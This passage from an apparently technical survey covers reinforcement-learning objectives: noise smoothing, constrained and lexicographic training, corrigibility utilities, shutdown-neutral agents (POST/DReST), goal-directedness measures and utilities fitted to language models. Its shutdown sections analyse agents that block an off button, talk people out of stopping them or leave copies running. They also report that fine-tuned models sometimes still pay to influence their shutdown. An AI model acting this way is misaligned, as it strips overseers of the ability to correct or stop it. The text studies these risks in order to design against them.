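Fractal objectives are mainly a concern when training robots and other continuous systems. A language model that writes at most a fixed number of tokens has finitely many possible outputs, so its training objective is as smooth as its token probabilities.

### Smoothing by policy noise

Random actions smooth a rough objective. Wang and colleagues (2024), whose hopper and quadrotor experiments were described earlier, show that Gaussian noise in an action smooths its value as heat diffusion smooths temperature along a metal bar. If the value contains a wave $\sin(kx)$, where $x$ is the action, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the wave's height by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, so the sharpest variations disappear first as the noise increases.

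| Feature of the landscape | Remaining height with $\sigma = 0.005$ | with $\sigma = 0.05$ | with $\sigma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripples 0.1 wide | 95% | 0.7% | 0% |
| A hill and valley 10 wide | 100% | 99.95% | 0.7% |

In this illustration, the smallest setting leaves the agent stuck among the ripples, the middle one removes the ripples but keeps the hill, and the largest removes the hill as well. No setting works for a narrow peak like the quadrotor's, because smoothing away the ripples also removes the peak. Wang and colleagues connect this to the uncertainty principle, which implies that a smoothing curve can't be narrow and also remove all fine detail.

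A blurred value is an average of nearby values, so some nearby action with less noise is always at least as good. If the agent can adjust its own noise, training therefore tends to reduce it, and the roughness returns. Two landscapes that look almost identical when blurred can be very different underneath, so as the noise falls, a small difference between two training runs can lead to very different final policies.

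Noise also doesn't guarantee that the policy as a whole improves. The smoothing argument applies to the action in one situation at a time, and improving the actions in different situations can require opposite changes to the same parameters.

Starting close to a good policy can avoid much of this. Wang and colleagues trained a double pendulum starting from an unstable policy that was close to a stable one. After 50 rounds, the policy kept the pendulum upright, and the value of its actions varied smoothly. The successful hopper policy started in a rough region but also ended in a smooth one. Chaos depends on how the agent behaves, so a policy that keeps the system stable can have a smooth objective around it even if most other policies don't.

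### Separating a bad objective from bad sampling

Poor estimates can cause failures that are easily blamed on a rough objective. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) examines why PPO usually beats the basic policy gradient on simulated robots. Both methods train a second network to supply the baseline, but PPO typically updates this network many more times per round. With more of these updates, the basic method matched or beat PPO on all the standard continuous-control tasks tested.

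Their explanation still involves roughness. Where the objective changes rapidly, a small policy update changes the expected reward a lot, and the second network needs more training to track the change. But they improved the results without smoothing the objective or changing the policy's update rule, so much of the basic method's poor performance must have come from errors in its estimates.

Engineers can distinguish the causes with measurements on a small version of the task:

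| Cause | Rewards at one prompt | Gradient estimates from two separate batches | Effect of halving a small step on the change in $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | often mixed | disagree, but agree better as the batches grow | halves it |
| Flat region | nearly all the same | both close to zero | halves it, but the change is tiny |
| Hidden structure | mixed | keep disagreeing at any affordable size | halves it, but the change is tiny |
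| Fractal landscape | vary | may agree, because policy noise smooths what they estimate | reduces it by much less than half |

For the last column, engineers should switch off the policy noise and repeat the measurement at several step sizes, since a single one can mislead. With an exponent of 0.15, halving the step size typically leaves about 90% of the change. If they suspect hidden structure, they can also replace the correct answers with random ones. If the average gradient looks the same as before, it contains little information about the task.

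One task can have several of these problems. For the 1-in-10,000 bug, a few hundred million attempts would solve the sampling problem by giving an accurate estimate of the gradient. But the estimate would be only 0.0001, so training would still need about 10,000 steps.

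## Training for hard limits, strict priorities and incomparable options

Gradient training increases a single number, so even with an exact gradient, it can't directly train an agent to put one aim strictly before another or to leave two options unranked. Engineers who want these preferences have to build them into that number, or train on several numbers and add a rule for combining them.

### Fixed bonuses

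Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 10 for obeying an instruction to shut down, and each task it completes is worth 1. The agent does better by shutting down if fewer than ten tasks remain, and by carrying on if more than ten remain. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that, in general, the bonus has to exceed the total value of all the tasks that depend on disobeying, and this total can grow without limit.

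An infinite bonus for obeying would give the agent no reason to do its work well. Obeying while doing good work would be worth $\infty + 2$ and obeying while doing poor work would be worth $\infty + 1$, which are equal.

Designers can choose a large enough finite bonus for obeying if they know the most that could be at stake. If an agent has at most 1,000 tasks worth at most 1 each, a bonus of 1,001 is enough when the agent knows what each action will lead to. When the agent is uncertain, the bonus fails in the same way as the large penalty on disaster described earlier, because the agent will accept a small enough chance of disobeying in order to complete more tasks.

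### Limits with an adaptive multiplier

Engineers can instead limit how often a violation may happen and let training find the penalty. Suppose the coding agent can test its patches on a copy of a web service or on the live service. Testing live raises its average reward from 0.5 to 1, but overloads the service 20% of the time. The owners will accept overloads in at most 5% of attempts. If the agent tests live with probability $p$, its expected reward is $J = 0.5 + 0.5\,p$ and its chance of an overload is $C = 0.2\,p$.

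Write $\delta$ for the limit, here 0.05. The method works as follows:

1. Combine the reward and the limit in one function, with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:
$$L(\theta,\lambda) = J(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(C(\theta) - \delta\big).$$
2. Hold the policy fixed and choose the $\lambda$ that makes $L$ smallest. If the policy respects the limit, the smallest value is $J$, at $\lambda = 0$. If it breaks the limit, $L$ falls without bound as $\lambda$ grows. The policy whose smallest $L$ is highest is therefore the one with the most reward among those that respect the limit.
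3. To look for that policy, move $\theta$ up the slope of $L$ and $\lambda$ down it. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(C-\delta)$, so the updates are
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla\big(J - \lambda C\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C-\delta)\big),$$
where $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are step sizes.

The penalty $\lambda$ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it. For example, training might start with $p = 0.5$ (so $\theta = 0$), $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\eta = 10$. The chance of an overload is then 0.1, which is 0.05 too high, so $\lambda$ rises to 1.5. The slope for $\theta$ is $(0.5 - 0.2 \times 1) \times 0.25 = 0.075$, which raises $p$ to about 0.52. The agent tests live more often because a penalty of 1 was too low to deter it. Two steps later $\lambda$ passes 2.5, the value at which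 the expected penalty cancels the gain, and $p$ starts to fall.

The multiplier keeps rising until $p$ drops below 0.25. By then it is too high, so $p$ falls too far. With very small steps, $p$ and $\lambda$ circle the solution forever, much as the two policies did in the game with circular preferences. The agent tests live 25% of the time on average over a full cycle, but $p$ may be well above or below 0.25 when training stops. Engineers have to damp the cycle or average over it.

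Rare violations are also hard to measure. If the limit is one overload in a million attempts and each batch has 1,000 attempts, almost every batch will contain no overloads, even when the agent overloads ten times as often as the limit allows. The estimate of $C$ is then 0, so $\lambda$ drifts down until an overload occurs.

### Optimal policies under limits and under strict priorities

A limit can require the agent to randomise, here by testing live 25% of the time. As with the safety and speed averages earlier, no single reward with a fixed penalty makes this mixed policy the only best one. Always testing live is best when the penalty per overload is below 2.5, never testing live is best when it is above 2.5, and every policy is equally good at exactly 2.5.

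The best policy under a limit can also depend on the mix of tasks the agent faces. Suppose that half of its tasks now involve no live service. Those tasks never cause an overload, so the agent can test live 50% of the time on the others and still average a 5% chance of overload. This violates the independence axiom, because the agent's behaviour in one kind of task has changed only because an unrelated kind became more common.

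Shakerinava and colleagues show that lexicographic objectives avoid both effects. In any setting with finitely many situations and actions, and a discount below 1 at every level of priority, some policy is best from every starting point, never randomises, and depends only on the current situation. The proof goes one level at a time:

1. For each situation, find the actions that are best for the top priority, and delete all the others.
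2. Every policy that uses only the remaining actions does equally well on the top priority. What is left is an ordinary problem with a single reward.
3. Find the best remaining actions for the next priority, delete the others, and repeat.

Each stage is a standard reinforcement learning problem, which always has a best policy of this kind. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to limits violating both the independence and continuity axioms, while lexicographic objectives violate only continuity. Their own model of an infinitely bad outcome doesn't discount the chance of disaster, so it doesn't meet the discount condition, but the same argument works there if every attempt ends within a fixed number of steps.

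They also compare the methods on a route-planning problem in which the shortest path to a target crosses an unsafe region. A penalty, or a limit above zero, can lead to a path that cuts through part of the region. A strict priority on safety, or a limit of exactly zero, leads to the shortest path that avoids the region. When every path has some risk, a limit of zero has no solution, but a strict priority still selects the path with the least risk.

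### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

The three-step proof also gives a training procedure, if engineers can tell when two actions tie on the top priority. Shakerinava and colleagues cite several existing algorithms but propose none. Skalse and others (2022) developed lexicographic versions of policy-gradient methods and of methods that estimate the value of each action. Wray and others (2015) proved that a lexicographic algorithm that estimates action values converges if each objective is allowed some slack, meaning that a policy counts as tied with the best when it falls short by less than a set amount.

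Slack is hard to avoid because estimates rarely tie exactly, even when the true values do. If one action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an overload and another has a two-in-a-million chance, an engineer needs about 12 million attempts with each to separate them by two standard errors. With fewer attempts, chance can determine which action looks safer, and under a strict priority that apparent difference overrides all lower-priority goals.

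A softmax policy creates a second difficulty, even when every estimate is exact. It gives every action a nonzero probability, so the coding agent always has some chance of testing live and can always reduce that chance further.

| Parameter $\theta$ | Chance of testing live | Chance of an overload |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| −5 | 0.67% | 0.13% |
| −10 | 0.0045% | 0.0009% |
| −20 | 0.0000002% | 0.00000004% |

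No value of $\theta$ is best for the top priority, so there is never a tie for the next priority to break. A strictly lexicographic learner would keep lowering $\theta$ forever and never begin to improve its work. In practice, engineers stop once the gradient becomes small enough, and their stopping point sets an unplanned amount of slack.

Training with deliberate slack has two stages. Engineers first minimise the chance of an overload, then maximise reward while keeping that chance within, say, 0.1 percentage points of the minimum. The second stage imposes a limit, so the multiplier method applies and has the same properties here. The agent uses up this allowance if doing so increases reward.

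| Objective | Best chance of testing live | Overloads per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 2 per overload | 100% | 200,000 |
| Limit of 5% | 25% | 50,000 |
| Strict priority, slack of 0.1 percentage points | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| Penalty of 3 per overload | 0% | 0 |
| Strict priority without slack | 0% | 0 |

A softmax policy can approach 0% but not reach it. A penalty of 3 gives the same answer as the strict priority here, but the two would differ if testing live earned more than 0.6 extra reward.

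Engineers can make the probability of a forbidden action exactly zero by having a program block the action before the agent executes it. All the remaining policies then tie on the top priority, and ordinary training can maximise reward among them. This works for a command that a filter can recognise, but not for a harm that depends on what happens later, or for a forbidden kind of text whose instances nobody can list in advance.

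### Obeying a shutdown instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues apply a strict priority to the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the instruction, and otherwise works competently. In their model, the agent chooses whether to shut down ($a = 1$ for yes, $a = 0$ for no) and what work to do ($x$). The instruction, $a^*$, takes the same two values as $a$. They require that the agent never stays on when $a^* = 1$ and never shuts down when $a^* = 0$, and that it has separate preferences about work and shutdown, neither of which depends on the other.

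The last requirement implies that the utility is the sum of a term for $a$ and a term for $x$. They prove that such a sum can meet the other two requirements only if the term for $a$ changes with the instruction. An agent with a fixed preference for staying on will try to prevent shutdown, and one with a fixed preference for shutting down will try to cause it.

This makes the preference hard to learn from comparisons. If the data don't record which instruction was in force, the reward model learns what people preferred on average. When most examples come from cases where people wanted the agent to stay on, the agent learns to stay on even when someone tells it to stop. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend building in the shutdown term and learning only the value of the work.

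A built-in bonus then fails with eleven tasks, as above, and their solution is to compare two numbers in order:

$$\Big(\ 1 \text{ if } a = a^*,\ \text{otherwise } 0;\ \ \text{total value of the work}\ \Big).$$

If the agent is told to shut down with eleven tasks left, it compares $(1, 0)$ for obeying with $(0, 11)$ for carrying on, and it obeys. It would also obey with a million tasks left. When two options both obey the instruction, the agent chooses the one with the better work, so it remains useful. The same structure could have more levels, and the paper suggests that instructions from a language model's developer could rank strictly above instructions from its users.

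They call this kind of utility necessary, but a finite bonus is enough if the agent has a known maximum workload and no uncertainty about its own obedience.

Benavoli and colleagues themselves raise the objection that an agent with "do not kill" as its top priority might refuse to drive out for a coffee, because driving always carries some chance of killing someone. They reply that the shutdown instruction is easier to handle because it is clear and people can prepare for its consequences. An aircraft's autopilot can safely switch off, for example, because a qualified pilot is there to take over.

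The reply works if the top priority concerns only the agent's own choice to obey, because any two ways of obeying then tie exactly. It fails if the top priority is for shutdown to succeed. Every program the agent runs might slightly raise the chance that the machine hangs while shutting down, and the agent would have to minimise that chance before considering anything else. The designers would also need a definition of obeying that doesn't let the agent technically comply while leaving a copy of itself running.

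The model by Benavoli and colleagues starts after the instruction has been given. An agent with this utility scores 1 on the top priority whichever instruction it receives, as long as it obeys. Before the instruction, it therefore chooses by the value of its work, and it can usually do more work if nobody tells it to stop. This could give it a reason to talk people out of telling it to stop, which a solution to the shutdown problem must prevent. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave time out of the model. They also leave open how to implement such a utility, and a trained softmax policy would approximate it only with slack.

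### Nayebi's five weighted components

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) covers more of the agent's behaviour, including what it tells people before they decide. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. In the basic game, the assistant can act at once (which disables its off switch), wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It can also send a message. The person and the assistant may each know things that the other doesn't.

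The assistant's utility has five parts:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
| $U_2$, access to the switch | minus any change in the expected chance that the switch works |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise |
| $U_4$, low impact | minus the average change in how well the situation serves a list of other goals, from −1 to 0 |
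| $U_5$, the task | between $-B$ and $B$ |

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum, $\alpha_1 U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5 U_5$, with weights in decreasing order and three required gaps:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

Here $c_{\min}$ is meant to be the impact penalty closest to zero that can occur. Such a smallest step exists only if the penalty takes finitely many values. With $B = 1$, $c_{\min} = -0.1$ and $\alpha_5 = 1$, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. The gaps ensure that meeting a higher priority is better even if everything below it goes as badly as possible:

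| Choice | Worst score if the assistant meets the priority | Best score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, or act at once | −10 | −11 |
| Tell the truth, or lie (while waiting) | 34 | 13 |
| No impact, or the smallest impact (while waiting and truthful) | 55 | 54.9 |

An optimal assistant therefore always waits, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and only then pursues the task. A better task result can't outweigh deference, because the task is worth at most $B$. An ordinary sum works because each priority is met or missed by a fixed amount. If the smallest possible impact were half as large, the weight on low impact would have to double relative to the task, and if impact could be arbitrarily small, no finite weight would be enough.

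A second theorem allows for errors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the assistant's shortfall from optimal planning plus four times the largest error in its learned utility. The chance that it acts without approval, lies or causes avoidable side effects is then at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right),$$

where the $\Delta$s are the differences between the two columns of scores. They are 1, 21 and 0.1 here, so keeping the bound below 1% requires $\varepsilon$ below 0.0009, on a scale where total utility ranges from −101 to 57. Multiplying the first four weights by ten allows an error about 12 times as large relative to that scale.

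This condition is hard to meet because the error must be small for every possible history. In the abstract, Nayebi describes learning each component to a small mean-squared error, but a network with a small average error can still be badly wrong about rare situations, and an optimising agent may seek those situations out.

The guarantee becomes much weaker over many rounds. A choice now can affect all later rewards, so each $\Delta$ has to exceed

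$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. Nayebi says that suitable weights exist for discounts below 1/3 in the most favourable case. The true threshold is lower. $\Delta_3$ can't exceed $\alpha_4$, while the sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$ because the three weights above $\alpha_4$ are larger still. The condition therefore requires $8\gamma/(1-\gamma) < 1$, or $\gamma < 1/9$. An agent with such a discount values a reward two rounds away at about 1% of an immediate one. For higher discounts Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping the safety components would also shrink the $\Delta$s.

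The bound on failure over $T$ rounds also contains the factor $1 + \gamma^{-1} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}$. With $\gamma$ below 1/9 and ten rounds, this factor is more than 400 million, so the bound is informative only if the errors are tiny.

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent. For example, if acting is worth −2, being off is worth −1 and the person approves everything, a perfectly corrigible assistant does harm. In the single-round game, the design benefits people if people switch the assistant off whenever its proposed action looks worse than shutdown and shutdown isn't harmful on average. The many-round version of this result has almost no content, because it requires the worst expected task result in safe play to be at least $B$, the maximum.

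Another of Nayebi's theorems is in tension with the five-part design's guarantees. It shows that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment where the agent can permanently replace its rewards with much larger ones. A weighted sum is a single reward, so the proof applies to it too. The five-part design gets its guarantees because it rewards waiting and because its game gives the agent no way to make such a replacement, which is a reason to prevent agents from changing their reward systems.

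The design's drawback is that a person has to approve every action. Nayebi suggests ways to measure each component in a language model, such as measuring truthfulness by checking statements against retrieved documents, but presents no trained agent.

### Agents without preferences between different lengths

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) tries to remove the agent's interest in when it gets shut down, so that no other motive has to outweigh it. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything the agent does until shutdown. The agent's preferences are incomplete by design. It prefers completing six tasks to completing five if both trajectories end in the evening, but it has no preference between a trajectory that ends at noon and one that ends in the evening.

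Thornley proves that POST, with some further conditions, leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for any given length of time. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be shut down at noon or in the evening. It can complete three tasks by noon or six by evening. Blocking the shutdown button would take as long as one task and raise the chance of running until evening to 90%.

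| | If it ends at noon | If it ends in the evening | Average, counting the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Blocks the button | 2 | 5 | 4.7 |

An ordinary agent blocks the button because 4.7 exceeds 4.5. An agent that ignores how likely each outcome is doesn't block it, because blocking would mean completing one fewer task in either outcome. It has the same reason not to spend time persuading people to let it run. If blocking didn't reduce the number of tasks completed, this argument would give the agent no reason to block the button or to refrain.

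An agent can't learn such a gap from forced comparisons, because they make incomparable options look like a noisy ranking. Thornley's method instead trains the agent to choose at random between trajectory lengths, using a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays a series of games and gets a smaller reward for choosing a length it has already chosen in that series.

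A simplified version shows why this leads to random choice. The agent plays two games without remembering the first when it plays the second. In each it earns the number of coins it collects, divided by the most it could have collected in a game of that length. It gets only 90% of this reward in the second game if it repeats the first game's length. If it plays perfectly and chooses the short game with probability $p$, its expected total is

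$$2 - 0.1\,\big(p^2 + (1-p)^2\big).$$

This is 1.9 if the agent always chooses the same length, and it reaches its maximum of 1.95 at $p = 0.5$. An ordinary reward for each game would give a straight line in $p$, with its maximum at one end. The curve arises because the second reward depends on the first choice. The curve is smooth, so policy gradients can climb it.

An agent that chooses randomly between the two lengths could find them equally good rather than incomparable. The earlier test of slightly improving one option can distinguish these cases. Doubling the coins in the long game also doubles the most the agent could collect there, so the reward doesn't change and the agent should still choose each length half the time. An agent that found the two lengths equally good would switch to the long game.

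Experiments measure two things. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, in bits:

$$-\sum_l P(l)\,\log_2 P(l).$$

With two possible lengths, this measure is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often, 0.47 if it splits its choices 90–10, and 0 if it always makes the same choice. At each length, the agent collects on average some fraction of the most coins it could expect to collect in a game of that length. Usefulness is the average of these fractions, weighted by how often the agent chooses each length.

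Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first trained simple agents this way in gridworlds, small grids where an agent collects coins and can press a button that changes the length of the game. The agents learned to be both neutral and useful. Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural-network agents and tested them on gridworlds they hadn't seen. Agents trained with DReST scored 11% higher on Usefulness than agents with a conventional reward when both used PPO, and 18% higher when both used A2C, another policy-gradient algorithm. These scores are relative to game length, so they don't show that the agents collected more coins in total.

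Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, and both scored nearly the maximum on both measures. They then tested the models on choices that differed from those in training. In these new choices, a model could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
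| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The large difference between the two rows matters because deployed programs usually sample from the model's possible answers instead of always taking the likeliest one. The trained models almost never pay to influence shutdown when the program takes the likeliest answer, but Qwen still does so about 30% of the time when it samples. An agent that fully met Thornley's condition would never pay, so training has moved the models closer to the condition, but they don't yet meet it. The models in these tests also only choose among stated options, which is much simpler than working for days with many indirect ways to affect when they stop.

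*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that neutrality makes agents give up too much. In one of its gridworlds, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets two coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. Both have a Usefulness of 1. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. With two possible lengths, a neutral agent always averages at least half of the best result, but with ten it could average as little as a tenth.

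The essay compares this to a man who doesn't pay his taxes because he would be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely. But Thornley's agent is designed to ignore its influence on its own lifespan, because an agent that considered this influence would have a reason to resist shutdown. The objection is therefore strongest when people want an agent to run for a long time and it has to act to stay on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that the usual arguments that capable agents would catastrophically resist shutdown depend on extra assumptions, such as that the agents would care very little about human preferences. Designers who reject those assumptions have less reason to accept the loss.

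## Judging whether a trained system acts on a utility function

Even when engineers train an agent towards particular preferences, the finished agent may not act on any utility function. Observers can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it does, because any behaviour fits some utility function.

### Why a utility always fits

Any deterministic policy maximises expected utility for some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is the one the policy picks at that point, and 0 otherwise. The policy always gets 1, the highest possible utility. The same construction applies to a good coding agent and to a program that prints the same word forever.

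A claim about an agent's utility therefore has content only if it compresses the agent's behaviour or predicts new behaviour. Suppose we ask an agent to choose between every pair of 500 outcomes. Recording an arbitrary set of answers takes 124,750 bits, one for each pair. If the answers follow a ranking, we can record the ranking instead, which takes about 3,770 bits. Almost no set of answers can be compressed this much, so finding a ranking that fits is informative. We can also fit the ranking to some of the pairs and test it on the others. The trivial utility fails both tests, because it is as long as the policy itself and we can't write it down without already knowing what the agent will do.

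### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the prediction test into a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), works as follows:

1. Choose which of the system's actions count as decisions, and choose a utility $U$ that depends on some features of the world.
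2. For each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. This policy assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$, it has the form
$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}}.$$
At $\beta = 0$ the agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action more reliably.
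3. Find the $\beta$ that best predicts the actual policy $\pi$, and compare its predictions with random guessing among the $n$ available actions:
$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s) - \log\tfrac1n\Big].$$

For a series of decisions, the measure adds up the terms in the last formula. The value of an action then has to include what the agent will do later, with the same degree of randomness:

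$$Q_t(d,s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[U_t + \tfrac1\beta\log\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,Q_{t+1}(d',s')}\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. This $Q_t$ replaces the expected utility in the exponent.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs one way. Let $U$ be 1 if it gets the cheese and $-1$ if it doesn't. If the mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction uses $\beta = \log 2$, which gives an 80% probability of running towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$, while random guessing gives $\log\tfrac12 = -0.69$. The MEG is the difference, 0.19.

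| Chance of running towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The result in the last row is intended, because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable from $U$ as one that always finds it, and the formula allows a negative $\beta$.

If the utility function is unknown, we can take the highest MEG over a set of candidate utility functions. If the candidates can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which brings back the triviality problem. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the utility depend only on other variables, such as where the cheese ends up. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative.

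A high score also doesn't identify the goal. In one experiment, an agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal region, which MacDermott and colleagues enlarged from one square to four. Optimal policies then scored lower against the true reward, because more policies do well on an easy task by accident. But searching over unknown utilities still produced a high score. The utility that best predicted the agent's behavior rewarded only the nearest goal squares, where the agent went, so it was narrower than the reward for which the policy was optimal.

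The score also depends on the situations the agent meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different parts of an environment and get very different scores. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. MacDermott and colleagues already concede part of this, since they treat MEG as the evidence provided by a chosen set of variables, so a low score may just mean that the evaluator chose the wrong ones. A high score isn't evidence that the utility function is smooth, because the mouse's utility has only two values.

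### The argument from exploitation

Some alignment researchers expect capable agents to satisfy the utility axioms, because others could exploit an agent that doesn't. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a cent for each swap around the cycle and end up where it started, three cents poorer. An agent with inconsistent probabilities also loses money. If it thinks rain has a 60% chance and no rain also has a 60% chance, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1.00 whatever the weather. They argue that training, competition or the agent's own planning will remove such losses, leaving an agent that maximises expected utility.

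There is some evidence for this pressure. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a study in which reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes made a language model's probabilities harder to exploit, although the training didn't target consistency. But this evidence is about beliefs, and an agent can have consistent beliefs without complete preferences.

Thornley objects that no theorem shows that an agent with incomplete preferences must be exploitable. In the supposed exploitation, an agent has no preference between a readable patch, Y, and a fast patch, X, or between Y and a slightly faster version of X. It swaps the faster version of X for Y, then Y for the original X, and ends up with a worse patch than it started with. But the agent can prevent this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the faster version of X, it refuses the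 original X and keeps Y. The agent has to remember what it turned down, but it doesn't have to rank X against Y.

One reply is that this agent still misses gains. Suppose half its jobs offer 0.3 more readability for 0.1 less speed, and the other half offer 0.3 more speed for 0.1 less readability. An agent that keeps what it has whenever it has no preference turns down every offer. If it committed in advance to accepting them all, it would gain 0.1 on average in both scores, so it has reason to do so by its own standards. More generally, if the agent can randomise between policies, any policy that no other policy beats on both scores maximises some weighted sum of the two. An agent following such a policy behaves, in that one decision problem, as if it had a single utility.

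I think this reply weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it. The weights can differ from problem to problem, so the agent may never settle on one utility function, and Thornley's rule still protects it from a sure loss.

The exploitation argument gives even less support to continuity. An agent that puts avoiding disaster strictly first can satisfy all the other axioms. It will pay any amount to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of disaster. A trader could get rich from this, but the agent never ends up worse off by its own ranking. Even if exploitation removed cycles and gaps from an agent's preferences, representing them might still require Hausner's list of numbers instead of a single utility. The argument also doesn't rule out a utility function with jumps or kinks.

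A useful agent with a single utility also wouldn't necessarily try to control as much of the world as possible. Its utility can depend on its actions as well as their results. For example, if the edit a reference agent would make stays inside the assigned repository, a coding agent could get utility 1 for making that edit. If not, it could get utility 1 for doing nothing. A utility can also be narrow. Chess programs play far better than any person, but they consider only legal moves and never try to win by breaking into the opponent's computer.

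The flexibility that makes the bare claim trivial also leaves room for agents with limits. The practical questions are whether engineers can train such agents and whether the agents can compete with less restricted ones. A test suite checks a patch within minutes, but a person may need much longer to decide whether the agent should have opened a certain file. Training an agent to imitate a less restricted one, except where that one breaks a rule, could require two training runs. Checking an agent's actions could also get harder as the agent becomes more capable than its overseers. These difficulties are serious, but they have to be estimated for particular systems and can't be estimated from the exploitation argument.

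### Utilities fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' stated preferences fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two events they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to average out any preference for one letter.

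They then fitted a mean utility $m$ and a spread $s$ to each outcome. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap in means by the combined spread,

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}},$$

and took the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $z$ as the chance that the model picks $x$. This resembles the Bradley-Terry model, but the noise is Gaussian and some outcomes can be noisier than others.

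The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with 25% for random answers. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were another outcome, and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's possible results. The gap was smaller for models with better general knowledge. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

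These utilities pass the compression and prediction tests, at least for the questions asked. But most random triples probably contain outcomes of very different value, which are easy to rank. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that people's intransitive choices are concentrated among options of nearly equal value. The low cycle rate is therefore weak evidence that close choices are transitive.

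Deciding when varying answers count against a utility function also requires a standard. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that variability doesn't by itself indicate irrationality. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applies two standards to ten Llama models. The first, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if a language model usually picks A over B and B over C, it also usually picks A over C. The second, the mixture model, allows a language model to use a different ranking each time it chooses, as long as each ranking is transitive.

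The annotators in the earlier example, who were equally divided among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, would satisfy the mixture model but fail weak stochastic transitivity. So would a language model that switched equally among three characters with these rankings. The Llama models had few violations of either standard, all in the chat and instruct versions.

### Wording, option order and forced choice

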